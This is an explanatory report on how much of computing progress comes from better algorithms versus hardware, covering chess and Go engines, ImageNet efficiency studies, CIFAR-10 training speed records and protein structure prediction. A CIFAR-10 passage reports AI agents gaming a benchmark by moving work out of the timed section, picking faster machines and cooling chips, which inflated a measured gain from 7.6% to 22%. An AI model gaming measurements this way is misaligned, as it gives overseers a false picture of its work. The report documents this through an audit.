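Chess engines are still improving long after they passed the best human players. In 2025 the Stockfish project released version 17.1, which gained up to 20 Elo points over its predecessor. Version 18, dated 31 January 2026 in NextChessMove's *Dev Builds » 20260131-1146* (2026), gained up to 46 points over version 17. Stockfish 19 gained up to 44 more with a new network design. An engine with a 44-point lead has an expected score of about 56%.

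These gains come from code, since the developers compare versions on equal terms, but they are measured in matches between versions of one engine and so probably overstate the difference against other opponents. They are also no longer easy to see in ordinary games, because two modern engines that start from a balanced position nearly always draw. Testers therefore give them unbalanced openings and let each engine play both sides. Stockfish 19 wins more than three times as many of these pairs of games as it loses to Stockfish 18. When the Stockfish project released version 16 in 2023, it noted that Stockfish's opponent in most championship finals was Leela Chess Zero, so two free projects had come to dominate the field.

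In late 2020, the Go program KataGo moved to a public training run in which volunteers generate the games, and its networks have grown much larger than those in the 2019 paper. It plays far above human level on a single consumer GPU, but its strength is uneven. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained an opponent to exploit KataGo, which won more than 97% of its games even when KataGo searched deeply enough to play at a superhuman level. The opponent won mostly by luring KataGo into misjudging large circular groups of stones, a trick that human amateurs could learn. KataGo's Elo rating did not reflect this weakness, since Elo averages over the opponents a program usually meets.

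## Image recognition at a fixed accuracy

An image classifier assigns a picture to a category, and its accuracy is the share of new pictures that it labels correctly. Researchers can hold that accuracy fixed and measure how much compute successive networks need to reach it. They usually test on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs that includes about 1.28 million for training. The wave of interest in neural networks began in 2012, when a network called AlexNet was more accurate on ImageNet than any earlier system.

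### The compute needed to match AlexNet

Hernandez and Brown, in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, compared AlexNet with 15 later networks, most of which they retrained from public code. Their target was the 79.1% top-5 accuracy of their own copy of AlexNet, meaning that its five best guesses included the correct category for 79.1% of the test pictures. For each network, they multiplied the operations per picture by the number of pictures in an epoch (one pass through the training set) and by the number of epochs needed to reach the target.

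The table lists the networks that held the record for least compute:

| Network | Year | Epochs to reach the target | Operations per picture (billions) | Gain over AlexNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 2012 | 90 | 0.77 | 1 |
| GoogLeNet | 2014 | 8 | 2.00 | 4.3 |
| MobileNet v1 | 2017 | 11 | 0.57 | 11 |
| ShuffleNet v1 | 2017 | 24 | 0.14 | 21 |
| ShuffleNet v2 | 2018 | 20 | 0.14 | 25 |
| EfficientNet-b0 | 2019 | 4 | 0.39 | 44 |

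The compute-equivalent gain of 44 over seven years means the compute requirement halved about every 16 months. Some well-known networks are missing because they did not reduce this requirement. VGG-11, for example, ended up more accurate than AlexNet but needed 38% more compute to reach AlexNet's accuracy.

Hernandez and Brown compared the 44-fold gain with Moore's law, which would have made chips about 11 times more efficient over the same years. On the logarithmic measure used for the solvers, code accounts for 61% of the combined gain. However, the factor of 11 is a rule of thumb, and they did not measure the chips used to train these networks.

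Code's share is much smaller when the comparison includes buying more chips. The compute used in the largest AI training runs grew about 300,000-fold between 2012 and 2018, while better code had made training on ImageNet 25 times more efficient by 2018. Multiplied together, these gains give a 7.5-million-fold increase, and code contributed a fifth of it on the same logarithmic measure. Hernandez and Brown call this combined estimate speculative, since it applies a gain measured on one image task to many kinds of systems.

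The factor of 44 also depends on details of the training runs. AlexNet's accuracy rose only from 78.8% to 79.1% over its last 28 epochs. If its training had stopped at 62 epochs, the measured gain would have been a factor of 30. The schedule for the learning rate, which sets how much a network changes at each training step, also affected the result. With the standard schedule, many of the later networks reached the target exactly when the rate dropped after 30 epochs. A smoother schedule often made their measured efficiency two to four times higher, with little effect on their final accuracy.

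Other details make 44 an underestimate. The copy of AlexNet probably had better starting values than the original, and nobody had tuned the newer networks to reach such modest accuracy quickly. The figure also leaves out AlexNet's own advance over earlier systems, which Hernandez and Brown think may have been larger than anything they measured.

### Changes in network design

Hernandez and Brown credit the gain mainly to five developments: sparser connections, batch normalisation, residual connections, automated search for network designs, and a better match between network size and the target accuracy. Batch normalisation keeps the values passing between layers within a steady range during training. Its inventors reported that it cut the compute needed to match an earlier network by a factor of 14. The automated search behind EfficientNet seems to have contributed a factor of about 1.8.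 These attributions are rough, because Hernandez and Brown ran only a few ablations and relied partly on the designers' own accounts of their networks.

ShuffleNet shows how sparser connections save compute. An image network represents a picture as a stack of grids called channels, each recording where some feature appears. In one common type of layer, the value at each position in an output channel is a weighted sum of the values at that position in all the input channels. With 240 input channels and 240 output channels, this takes 240 × 240 = 57,600 multiplications at each position.

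ShuffleNet divides the channels into groups and computes each output channel only from the inputs in its own group. With three groups of 80, the layer needs 3 × 80 × 80 = 19,200 multiplications, a third as many as without groups. If the groups stayed the same from layer to layer, features detected in different groups could never combine, so the network reorders the channels between layers to give each new group some channels from every old one. Reordering needs no multiplications, and information still spreads across all the channels, but over two layers instead of one.

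Most of these changes have little to do with photographs. For example, AlphaGo Zero also used residual connections, and so do modern language models. Some of the progress measured in this narrow domain therefore came from methods that also improved more general systems.

### Dividing credit among algorithms, compute and data

Erdil and Besiroglu asked how much of the rise in ImageNet accuracy came from algorithms, from compute and from data. They retrained nothing, and instead collected published results for 124 models. They scored each model by its top-1 accuracy, the share of pictures for which its single best guess was correct. They then fitted this formula, shown here without its noise term:

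P = σ(C) × σ(D), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

C = α₁ + α_Year · (Year − 2012) + α_compute · log(compute)

D = β₁ + β_Year · (Year − 2012) + β_data · log(data)

P is accuracy, C is effective compute and D is effective data. C and D are on logarithmic scales, relative to AlexNet's values. The function σ converts each of C and D to a number between 0 and 1, so a shortage of either limits accuracy. As in the language model study by Ho and colleagues, the year represents algorithmic progress.

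In the fitted model, a year of algorithmic progress raises C by 0.159, and doubling the compute raises it by 0.154 × log 2, or about 0.107. A year of progress therefore equals about one and a half doublings of compute, or one doubling every eight months. Erdil and Besiroglu repeated the fit on many random resamplings of the data and reported the average, 8.95 months. The year had no clear effect on D, so they concluded that better algorithms had mostly saved compute and done little to reduce the need for data.

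The nine-month figure has a 95% interval of 3.55 to 25.4 months. Over seven years, the slow end would reduce the compute requirement tenfold, and the fast end would reduce it about 13-million-fold. Tenfold is slightly below the factor of 11 from Moore's law, so these data cannot rule out that algorithms improved no faster than chips. The interval is wide partly because the data set is small and most of its models come from later years. Very different sets of coefficients also fitted the data about equally well.

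Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, still uses this estimate, with the same interval of 4 to 25 months, as one of four measures of how fast AI becomes more efficient. The other three concern language models. The four rates differ by about a factor of ten, and Tadepalli found that uncertainty about the rate of efficiency progress mattered more to his forecast than all his other inputs combined.

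Erdil and Besiroglu divided the credit for a gain in accuracy using Shapley values, the averaging method introduced earlier for the SAT solvers. The order in which improvements are added matters because accuracy cannot exceed 100%, so a later improvement has less room to help. Suppose a network from 2020 uses a thousand times AlexNet's compute on the same amount of data. With the published coefficients, the formula gives accuracies of 60.7% for AlexNet, 78.4% with eight years of better algorithms alone, 75.0% with the extra compute alone, and 84.0% with both.

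If the algorithms arrive first, they add 17.7 percentage points. If they arrive after the compute, they add only 9.0 or so. The average is about 13.4 of the total 23.4 points, which gives algorithms 57% of the credit and compute 43%. When data also grows there are six possible orders, and the method averages over all of them. Some of the results for real pairs of models were:

| From | To | Algorithms | Compute | Data |
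|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | ResNet-50 | 65% | 35% | no change |
| AlexNet | ResNeXt-101 | 71% | 29% | no change |
| AlexNet | ViT-e | 42% | 44% | 15% |
| ResNet-50 | ViT-e | 34% | 41% | 25% |
| ResNeXt-101 | BiT-L | 25% | 50% | 25% |

Algorithms accounted for most of the improvement in the early years, and compute accounted for more of it in the later ones. Erdil and Besiroglu conclude that algorithms and hardware contributed roughly equally, but they measured compute, which also grew because developers bought more hardware and trained for longer. Better chips must therefore account for a smaller share than the one listed in the compute column.

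### Why the two estimates differ

Hernandez and Brown's 16 months lies well inside Erdil and Besiroglu's interval, so the two studies may not disagree. Erdil and Besiroglu still give two reasons why their figure is shorter. One is that AlexNet's accuracy is an easy target, which makes algorithmic progress look slower. Their own calculations give this little support. Their formula implies a halving time of 7.7 months at a top-1 accuracy of 60%, close to AlexNet's level, and 6.7 months at 80%. The halving time changes greatly only near the limit of what the best models could do, falling from 5.4 months at 84% to 0.7 months at 88%. Hernandez and Brown also tried a harder target, the accuracy of ResNet-50, and found a halving time of 17 months.

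The other reason is that a retrained copy of an old network runs on modern software libraries, so a comparison of retrained networks may miss improvements in those libraries. This could matter if the studies measured time or money, but Hernandez and Brown counted operations, and a faster library performs the same operations in less time. Similarly, Erdil and Besiroglu estimated the compute of most of their models from the network's design and the length of its training.

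The choice of models probably matters more. Hernandez and Brown followed whichever network reached the target accuracy with the least compute, and several of these networks were designed for efficiency. Erdil and Besiroglu fitted a trend to the best models in each publication, mostly ones built for high accuracy. They also excluded networks designed by automated search, such as the EfficientNet that produced the 44-fold gain.

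### Speed records on CIFAR-10

When a contest fixes the chip, competitors can train faster only by changing the code. CIFAR-10 is a set of 60,000 small colour pictures in ten categories, with 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. In DAWNBench, a Stanford contest that ran from 2017 to 2020, competitors tried to train a network to 94% accuracy on CIFAR-10 as fast as possible. A person who tried the task in 2011 scored about the same.

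When the first round closed in 2018, the fastest entry on a single GPU took 341 seconds, according to Cambridge Network's *sets new deep learning standard*. Its programmer, Ben Johnson, had used a smaller network, higher learning rates and lower-precision arithmetic. David Page then cut the time to 26 seconds on one V100, an Nvidia GPU. Some of the early savings came from removing waste. Lambda's *ResNet9* attributes one of the larger savings, 70 seconds from a starting time of 356, to changing the precision of one operation to avoid a bug in the software library.

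An entry could also win by using more chips. The contest's table, Stanford DAWN's *cifar10 training*, includes a 10-second entry from December 2019 that used eight V100s. It was faster than Page's program but used 80 GPU-seconds, about three times as many as his.

Later record-setters agreed on a single A100, the successor to the V100:

| Record | Seconds | Chip |
|---|---|---|
| Johnson, 2018 | 341 | One GPU |
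| Page, 2019 | 26 | One V100 |
| hlb-CIFAR10, 2023 | 6.3 | One A100 |
| Jordan, 2024 | 3.29 | One A100 |
| Later version of Jordan's program | 2.59 | One A100 |
| Hiverge | 1.98 | One A100 |
| Claude Fable 5, 2026 | 1.83 | One A100 |

The hlb-CIFAR10 project started at about 18.1 seconds on the A100, according to its description on Ecosyste.ms, so code alone has since made training about ten times faster on that chip. *94% on CIFAR-10 in 3.29 Seconds on a Single GPU* (Jordan, 2024) estimates that Page's program would take about 10.4 seconds on an A100. By that estimate, the new chip made the same code 2.5 times faster, and better code then made training another 5.7 times faster. Measured on a log scale, code accounts for about 65% of the total speedup. Its share would be lower if the records also counted the faster chips Nvidia has released since the A100.

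Jordan began with an ordinary network that took 18.3 seconds to train and added one change at a time. The largest cut in training time, to 8.0 seconds, came from whitening, a technique Page had used before him. Neighbouring pixels usually have similar colours, so their raw values repeat much of the same information. Before training, the program finds the main patterns of variation in patches of two by two pixels. It then sets the first layer to measure how strongly each pattern is present, so that the measurements are uncorrelated and vary by the same amount. The network therefore doesn't have to learn this step.

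Jordan's own contribution was smaller. Programmers usually mirror each training picture at random so the network learns from both versions, but half of the pictures then appear the same way round in two successive epochs. Jordan alternated the versions, so every two successive epochs include both versions of every picture. This and several borrowed changes brought the time down to 3.83 seconds. Compiling the program to use the GPU more fully then cut the time to 3.29 seconds. Compiling didn't reduce the number of operations, so it isn't algorithmic progress as defined here. Speed records generally combine both kinds of saving.

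Jordan also tested how the changes interact. Initializing each later layer to pass its input through unchanged cut training from 21 epochs to 18 when he added it to a basic version. Removing it from the finished program raised training from 9.9 epochs to 12.8. The difference was about 3 epochs both times, but the speedup was a factor of 1.17 in the basic version and 1.29 in the finished one. Removing a change from a finished system can therefore give a larger factor than adding the same change to an early one.

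The latest record in the table came from a test of AI agents by the research group Fulcrum, described in *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming* (2026). Anthropic's general-purpose model Claude Fable 5 started from the Hiverge program, and its best change was to begin training on pictures shrunk to 24 by 24 pixels and move to the full 32 by 32 in stages, so that each early step took less computation. Programmers had long used this idea for ImageNet, but it had not appeared in the public CIFAR-10 records.

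Fulcrum had to audit the result because the agents also found ways to lower the measured time without training more efficiently. Fable moved preparatory work outside the timed part of the program, looked for faster machines among supposedly identical ones, and let the chip cool for a minute before each run. Fulcrum's automatic timing showed an improvement of 22% over Hiverge, but the audit reduced this to 7.6%. Isolating the effect of code therefore requires strict rules, even when every entry runs on the same model of chip.

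### The cost of finding improvements

All these figures count only the final training run, not the experiments that led to it. Hernandez and Brown list this among the main limits of their study, and note that automated design searches widen the gap between the compute used for the final run and the compute used for the experiments. EfficientNet needed a forty-fourth of AlexNet's compute, but a search program had first tried many other designs.

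Small improvements take many runs to detect because accuracy varies by chance from one run to the next. Jordan calculates that confirming an improvement of 0.02 percentage points takes about 133 runs. Those runs would take one GPU 11.1 hours with a standard network and 7.3 minutes with his. Faster code, like faster hardware, therefore speeds up the search for further improvements. The search can still require a lot of computation. Fulcrum allowed each agent up to 100 million tokens (fragments of text) per attempt. In a similar contest for small language models, described in Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), agents used about 14,000 GPU-hours to cut the record from 2,990 training steps to 2,930.

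Once somebody has published a better method, everyone can use it without repeating the search for it, so the compute-equivalent gain correctly measures what later users save. But finding the method often took a great deal of cheap compute, as it did with the chess and Go programs.

### Higher targets

An efficiency gain measured at an old accuracy target can be smaller at a higher one. EfficientNet-b0 needed about a twentieth of ResNet-50's compute to reach AlexNet's accuracy, but a slightly larger EfficientNet needed a tenth to match ResNet-50's own accuracy. The likely reason is that ResNet-50 is larger than it needs to be to reach AlexNet's accuracy. When Hernandez and Brown shrank it to suit that target, its compute requirement fell by a factor of 2.1, which is enough to explain the difference.

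On CIFAR-10, better code has saved more compute at the higher accuracy target. According to uithub's *cifar10 airbench*, a later version of Jordan's program reaches 94% with about a fifth less compute than his 2024 version, and 96% with less than half as much. The code for 96% also needed different methods from the start, including a larger network with residual connections, so tricks that save time at 94% may not help at 96%. The rate of progress at either target therefore can't be used to forecast progress at the other.

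Even with better code, higher accuracy also takes much more compute. Jordan's 2024 programs used 3.6 × 10¹⁴ FLOP to reach 94%, about four times that amount to reach 95%, and twenty times that amount to reach 96%. But better code has sometimes both raised accuracy and reduced compute. The best network of 2011 reached only 80.5% on CIFAR-10, and training it took 26 times as much compute as Jordan's program needs for 94%.

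Programmers have spent years tuning the CIFAR-10 records to one data set and one accuracy, so some of the gains may not carry over to other tasks. The AlgoPerf competition was designed to reward training methods whose gains do carry over. *Accelerating Neural Network Training* (2025) describes its first round, in which ten teams entered 18 methods. The organisers compared how quickly each method reached set results on several tasks, all on the same hardware. Distributed Shampoo won the category that allowed tuning for each task. It uses a more elaborate rule for adjusting a network's weights than the popular Adam method, but training still took less time.

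## Protein structure prediction by special-purpose machines and by learned models

A protein is a chain of amino acids, called residues, that folds into a particular three-dimensional shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Biologists can read the sequence cheaply, but measuring the folded shape takes months or years of laboratory work. For more than fifty years researchers have therefore tried to compute the shape from the sequence. D. E. Shaw Research, a company in New York, built special computers to simulate how a protein's atoms move. DeepMind trained neural networks on shapes that biologists had already measured. The two efforts overlapped, so protein folding allows a fairly direct comparison of better hardware with better code.

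### The cost of simulating a fold

The hardware route relies on molecular dynamics, a method that simulates every atom in a protein and the water around it. At each step, the program calculates the force on every atom, using a set of formulas called a force field, and then moves each atom slightly. The steps must be very short because bonded atoms vibrate about 10¹⁴ times a second. But most biological processes take between microseconds and seconds, according to *Sampling of the conformational landscape of small proteins with Monte Carlo methods*. With steps of 2.5 femtoseconds (2.5 × 10⁻¹⁵ seconds), simulating one microsecond takes 400 million steps, and one second takes 400 trillion.

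The computation needed for each simulation step grows with the number of atoms, and the number of steps grows with the folding time. Larger proteins also tend to fold more slowly, so both usually increase together. Extra chips can speed up each step by dividing the atoms among them, but they cannot work on later steps in advance, because each step starts from the positions that the previous one produced.

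In 1998 Duan and Kollman ran the first simulation to cover a full microsecond, modeling a protein fragment of 36 residues. It took two months of processor time, according to *Bridging Molecular Docking to Molecular Dynamics in Exploring Ligand-Protein Recognition Process*, and the fragment did not fold completely. *When fast is better* describes how other groups instead ran thousands of very short simulations on separate machines, hoping that a few would capture a protein folding unusually quickly. Ten years after the first microsecond simulation, the longest published simulation of a protein covered only 10 microseconds and had taken more than three months on a supercomputer.

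### Anton's circuits and network

D. E. Shaw Research designed its Anton computers to run single, very long simulations. The first full machine, with 512 identical chips, began operating in October 2008. *Millisecond-Scale Molecular Dynamics Simulations on Anton* (Shaw, Dror and colleagues, 2009) describes how the machine divides the simulated space into 512 boxes and assigns the atoms in each box to one chip. Every chip has 32 fixed circuits that calculate the forces between pairs of nearby atoms, and programmable cores for less regular work.

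Forces between nearby pairs of atoms take 64% of the running time on an ordinary processor, so a machine that calculated them instantly would be only 1 / 0.36 = 2.8 times faster overall. The designers therefore rewrote other parts of the calculation to suit the fixed circuits they had built for nearby pairs. Programs usually handle the electrical forces between distant atoms by spreading the charges over a grid, and the designers changed the spreading formula so that the circuits could do this step too. They also treated more pairs of atoms as near, which let them use a coarser grid.

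This last change makes the calculation slower on an ordinary processor and faster on Anton. The table gives the time for one step in a simulation of a common test protein:

| Settings | One ordinary processor core | Anton with 512 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Usual settings, with fewer near pairs and a fine grid | 88,500 microseconds | 39.2 microseconds |
| Anton's settings, with more near pairs and a coarse grid | 184,500 microseconds | 15.4 microseconds |

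These four numbers are a small time-leap test. The new settings alone make the simulation about half as fast, the new machine alone makes it about 2,300 times as fast, and together they make it about 5,700 times as fast. Averaging over the two orders in which the changes could be made, as with the SAT solvers, gives the new settings only about 1% of the credit on a logarithmic scale. That figure is a poor measure of the algorithms' value because the designers developed the circuits and the algorithms for each other. The 5,700-fold speedup is also for 512 chips relative to a single core. Shaw and colleagues put Anton's speed at about 100 times that of the best simulation programs on the fastest general-purpose machines.

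Much of this advantage came from faster communication between chips. A message between two chips took tens of nanoseconds on Anton, compared with microseconds on an ordinary cluster, and each chip exchanged thousands of messages in a typical step. On an ordinary cluster, waiting for messages could easily take longer than the 15 microseconds Anton needed for the whole step. Anton is good evidence that better-connected hardware can make a calculation practical when buying more ordinary chips would not, at least if its steps must run in order.

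### Small proteins folded from physics

Anton simulated more than 15 microseconds a day, so a millisecond took about two months. *Atomic level characterization of the structural dynamics of proteins* (Shaw et al., 2010) reports that two small proteins, villin and a WW domain called FiP35, folded in simulation from fully stretched chains to within about 1 ångström of their measured shapes, less than the width of a carbon atom. FiP35 took 38 microseconds of simulated time, or about two and a half days on Anton.

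Anton's speed only partly explains this success. An earlier simulation of FiP35 had covered 10 microseconds without reaching the right shape, and later work attributed this failure to the force field. The Anton team used an improved force field as well as a faster machine. The better force field counts as algorithmic progress because it needed about the same computation as the old one.

A year later, *How Fast-Folding Proteins Fold* (Lindorff-Larsen, 2011) reported a larger test on 12 protein domains (parts that fold independently) with 10 to 80 residues, most of them already known to fold quickly. Eleven folded to their measured structures with a single force field. The twelfth was unstable in simulation, so Lindorff-Larsen's team replaced it with a related domain that did fold. The simulations covered about 8 milliseconds in total and included more than 400 folding or unfolding events.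 For 8 of the 12 domains, the most typical simulated shape was within 2 ångströms of the measured one. The largest errors were all in three-helix bundles, which the team took as a hint of a small remaining flaw in the force field.

These results showed that a physical simulation with enough computation can find the folded shape of a small protein. But at 15 microseconds of simulated time a day, one machine would need about 530 days to simulate the 8 milliseconds. Simulating a protein that takes one second to fold would take 183 years, or almost two years on a machine 100 times faster.

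D. E. Shaw Research has since built two more generations. Adams, Batson and colleagues (2021), in *The Anton 3 ASIC*, compare the chips:

| | Anton 1 | Anton 2 | Anton 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year the design went to the factory | 2007 | 2012 | 2020 |
| Transistors (billions) | 0.2 | 2.0 | 31.8 |
| Circuits for pairs of atoms | 32 | 76 | 528 |
| Clock speed of those circuits (gigahertz) | 0.97 | 1.65 | 2.8 |
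| Communication between chips (terabits a second) | 0.6 | 2.7 | 5.6 |
| Power (watts) | 30 | 190 | 360 |

From the first chip to the third, the number of pair circuits multiplied by their clock speed rose 48-fold, while communication between chips grew only about ninefold. *The Specialized High-Performance Network on Anton 3* (2022) describes this as a general problem, since neither the capacity nor the delay of links between chips is improving as fast as computing within a chip. The designers responded by sending less data, for example by compressing messages in ways that suit molecular dynamics.

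Shaw and Moraes (2021) state in *Anton 3* that the new machine is over 100 times faster than any other available supercomputer at these simulations. The first Anton had about the same lead in 2009, but keeping it took two new chip designs. Even MDGRAPE-4A, a simpler machine for molecular dynamics, cost about $6.5 million to develop, according to *Accelerators for Classical Molecular Dynamics Simulations of Biomolecules*, and its developers estimated that the latest Anton was 10 to 100 times faster.

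### The first AlphaFold and the CASP contests

The main test of structure prediction is CASP, a contest held every two years since 1994. Entrants receive the sequences of proteins whose structures laboratories have measured but not yet published, so nobody can look up the answer. Accuracy improved slowly until 2016, and *AlphaFold 2 and NMR Spectroscopy* notes that methods still could not predict difficult proteins well during that time.

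DeepMind first entered the CASP structure prediction competition in 2018 with AlphaFold 1, which compared a protein's sequence with those of its evolutionary relatives. If two residues touch in the folded protein, a mutation in one often goes with a mutation in the other, so pairs that change together are probably close. A convolutional network, the usual type for images at the time, turned these patterns into a table of likely distances between residues. A separate procedure then searched for a shape that fitted the table.

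CASP's assessors rank entrants by summed z-scores, which measure how far each prediction is above the average entry. *An Overview of Alphafold's Breakthrough* gives AlphaFold 1 a score of 52.8 on the hardest class of targets, against 36.6 for the next group. AlphaFold 2, an entirely new system, won the 2020 contest with 244.0 against 90.8 over a wider set of targets. DeepMind's lead over second place clearly widened, but the rise from 52.8 to 244.0 doesn't measure its progress, because the targets and the competitors changed.

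CASP also uses an absolute score called GDT, which runs from 0 to 100 and averages the shares of residues that lie within four set distances of their true positions. AlphaFold 2's median was 92.4. *Applying and improving AlphaFold at CASP14* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) treats a score above 90 as comparable to a laboratory measurement, and the best of AlphaFold 2's five attempts passed that level for 58 of 92 domains. AlphaFold 2's median backbone error was 0.96 ångströms, compared with 2.8 for the next best method. DeepMind's researchers adjusted a few predictions by hand, but a later version performed equally well without such adjustments.

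### From sequence to structure in AlphaFold 2

AlphaFold 2 also starts with the sequences of a protein's relatives, but it replaces AlphaFold 1's separate search with a network that directly produces each atom's position. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) describes the steps.

First, ordinary search programs collect related sequences and line them up in a table, with one row per protein and one column per residue. They also look for measured structures of similar proteins, which the network can use as templates. The network then builds a second table to record the relative position of every pair of residues.

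The main part of the network, the Evoformer, passes information back and forth between the two tables through 48 blocks of layers. When two residues mutate together in the first table, the network updates the entry for that pair in the second, and the pair entries then affect which columns of the first table the network compares next. To keep the pair table geometrically consistent, the network also updates each pair using the other two sides of every triangle that includes it. For example, if residue A is close to B and B is close to C, then A cannot be far from C.

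The last part, the structure module, treats each residue as a small rigid piece that can move and turn freely. All the pieces start at the same point, facing the same way, and the module moves them into place over several rounds. It can pull the chain apart during these rounds, which lets it correct one region without shifting all the others. The whole network then runs three more times on its own output, a technique called recycling. Finally, the network estimates how accurate each part of its prediction is.

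Jumper and colleagues trained versions without individual components and found that many of them contributed to the accuracy. *The AlphaFold2 Method Paper* (AlQuraishi, 2021), a commentary by a biologist who later helped to build an open copy of the system, highlights invariant point attention, the part of the structure module that processes positions in space. Removing it made almost no difference as long as recycling remained, but removing both reduced accuracy considerably, so either component could apparently largely compensate for the loss of the other. AlQuraishi also thought that recycling mattered little by itself, although Jumper and colleagues write that it improves accuracy markedly.

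These ablations measure accuracy, not compute, so they do not give a compute-equivalent gain like KataGo's factor of 50. Still, AlQuraishi had expected DeepMind to rely on its enormous computing resources and concluded that better design had mostly made them unnecessary. For example, DeepMind trained on fragments of 256 residues instead of whole proteins. In the contest, it averaged over several runs of the network for each prediction, but it later found that one run was about as accurate and eight times faster.

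### Decades of measured structures

AlphaFold 2 needed data that physics simulations do not require. By 2021, laboratories had determined the structures of around 100,000 different proteins. If each had taken only three months, that would be 25,000 years of work. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction for the human proteome* (Tunyasuvunakool, Adler and colleagues, 2021) reports that the measured structures still covered only 17% of the residues in human proteins. *Starting at Go* (Rothman, 2023) also describes AlphaFold as built on decades of experimental work and on earlier statistical methods.

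Accuracy also depended on the sequence databases. One of them, which DeepMind's collaborators assembled for the purpose, groups 2.2 billion protein sequences into families. When Jumper and colleagues removed this database, the mean GDT score fell by 0.4 points, and when they removed another large one it fell by 0.7. Removing both lowered it by 6.1 points, because each could largely make up for the loss of the other. Even then, most proteins' scores hardly changed, but a few fell by more than 20 points. Accuracy drops sharply when a protein has fewer than about 30 known relatives, and having more than about 100 improves it little.

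AlphaFold 2 also trained partly on its own predictions. An early version predicted about 356,000 structures that nobody had measured, and the final version trained on these predictions three times as often as on measured structures. This considerably improved its accuracy.

Better code also reduced the number of measured structures that the system needed. Ahdritz, Bouatta and colleagues (2024), in *OpenFold*, rebuilt AlphaFold 2 with public training code and trained it on random samples of its data. The accuracy score here, lDDT, runs from 0 to 1 and checks whether distances between neighbouring residues are correct:

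| Protein chains used for training | lDDT |
|---|---|
| All, about 132,000 | 0.83 at its peak |
| 10,000 | just over 0.81 |
| 1,000 | 0.64 |

AlphaFold 1, which had trained on more than 100,000 chains, had a median of 0.62 in the 2018 contest. The new design reached roughly the same level with about a hundredth as many structures. The factor of a hundred is approximate because the test proteins were different, and the small samples still came with full sets of related sequences. The result still contrasts sharply with image recognition, where Erdil and Besiroglu found that better algorithms had done little to reduce the need for data. AlphaFold 2's designers built known facts about geometry and evolution into the network, so it had less to learn from examples.

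Ahdritz and colleagues also removed whole types of structure from the training set. Proteins consist largely of spirals called helices and flat strands called sheets. A version trained almost entirely on helices still scored 0.69 on the standard test set, and one trained almost entirely on sheets scored 0.71. Both made mistakes on the unfamiliar type but usually got the overall shape roughly right, which would be hard to explain if the network had only memorised known structures.

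### Whether older machines could have trained it

DeepMind trained each AlphaFold 2 model on 128 cores of Google's third-generation TPUs for about 11 days, or about 1,400 core-days. The contest entry used five models, so the total was up to about 7,000 core-days. Folding FiP35 once on the first Anton took 512 chips for two and a half days, or about 1,300 chip-days. The chips are too different for an exact comparison, but DeepMind trained one model that works on nearly any protein in about as much chip time as it took to fold a single protein of some 35 residues on Anton.

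Suppose that somebody had known the design of AlphaFold 2 in 2010. At the pace of Moore's law, the chips of that year would have been 32 times slower. Chips for neural networks improved faster than that, partly because they use less precise arithmetic, so a factor of 100 is a safer assumption. The training run for one model would then have needed:

| Assumed speed of a 2010 chip | Chip-days | Time on 128 chips | Time on 4,096 chips |
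|---|---|---|---|
| 1/32 of a TPU core | 45,056 | 352 days | 11 days |
| 1/100 of a TPU core | 140,800 | 3 years | 34 days |

Tianhe-1A, the world's fastest supercomputer in late 2010, had about 7,000 GPUs. On the slower assumption, it could have trained one model in about 20 days if the work had been spread efficiently across all of them. That would have been difficult because GPUs had much less memory then. The network's memory use grows roughly with the square of the protein's length, so a chip with a quarter of the memory could handle fragments only about half as long.

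A slightly worse model would have needed far less computing. OpenFold reached about 90% of its final accuracy after 1,500 of its roughly 50,000 GPU-hours of training. On GPUs 100 times slower, that part of the training would take 150,000 GPU-hours, or seven weeks on 128 GPUs. Training on 10,000 protein chains seems to be enough for nearly the same early accuracy, and the archive of measured structures already held far more than that in 2010. The sequence databases were much smaller then, so predictions for proteins with few known relatives would have been worse.

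The final training run was therefore probably possible on the best machines of 2010, although awkward and expensive. Developing the design would have been much harder. With 128 modern GPUs, a researcher can train a trial version to 90% accuracy in half a day. If each trial had taken seven weeks, DeepMind could have tested far fewer ideas. As with the chess engines and image networks, cheap compute may have mattered more for finding the method than for using it. DeepMind did not report in its paper how much compute it used for experiments, so the size of this effect is unknown.

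Learned models clearly did better than special-purpose machines at predicting folded shapes. AlphaFold 2 takes about a minute on one GPU to predict the structure of a protein of 384 residues, plus the time to search the databases. In the published studies described here, no Anton machine has folded a protein that long from a stretched chain, so we can't calculate a compute-equivalent gain. It is harder to credit the result to better code alone, because AlphaFold 2 was trained on specialised chips (TPUs) and replaced most of the physical calculation with information from measured structures and related sequences.

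A little of that information also helps simulation. *Combined approaches from physics, statistics, and computer science for ab initio protein*, a 2018 review, describes how one group gave its simulations a list of residues that were probably in contact, based on the protein's sequence. Although the list was only partly reliable, it narrowed the search enough for the simulations to predict the shapes of small proteins accurately in CASP without new hardware.

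### Later models

DeepMind and its sister company Isomorphic Labs published AlphaFold 3 in 2024. It predicts how proteins fit together with DNA, RNA and small molecules such as drugs. It replaces the structure module with a diffusion model, which starts with the atoms in random positions and gradually moves them into place. The paper appeared without the code, and other groups soon trained similar open models, including Chai-1 and Boltz-1. Boltz-2, from 2025, also estimates how strongly a small molecule binds to a protein. These models run on the same kinds of GPU as other neural networks, so the work that began with AlphaFold has continued without special machines for biology.

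### Motion and rare states

Many proteins work by changing shape, and a single predicted structure does not show how. One target in the 2020 contest was a transporter, a protein that carries molecules across a cell's membrane by opening first to one side and then to the other. AlphaFold 2's five initial predictions were almost identical and showed only one of these states. DeepMind's researchers tried to obtain the other by giving the network only templates in that state, but the templates had little effect. The predictions followed the templates only after the researchers cut the number of related sequences from more than 5,000 to 30. This worked because they already knew that the protein had two states.

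Simulation can find such states without prior knowledge of them. In its millisecond run, Anton simulated BPTI, a small, well-studied protein, as it moved among a few distinct shapes. Changes between shapes were more than a thousand times slower than movements within each shape, so a much shorter run would probably have missed most of the changes. Simulations also show how fast a protein folds and in what order its parts form. FiP35 folded in about 10 microseconds on average in simulation, compared with 14 in the laboratory, and one of its hairpin-shaped sections nearly always formed before the other.

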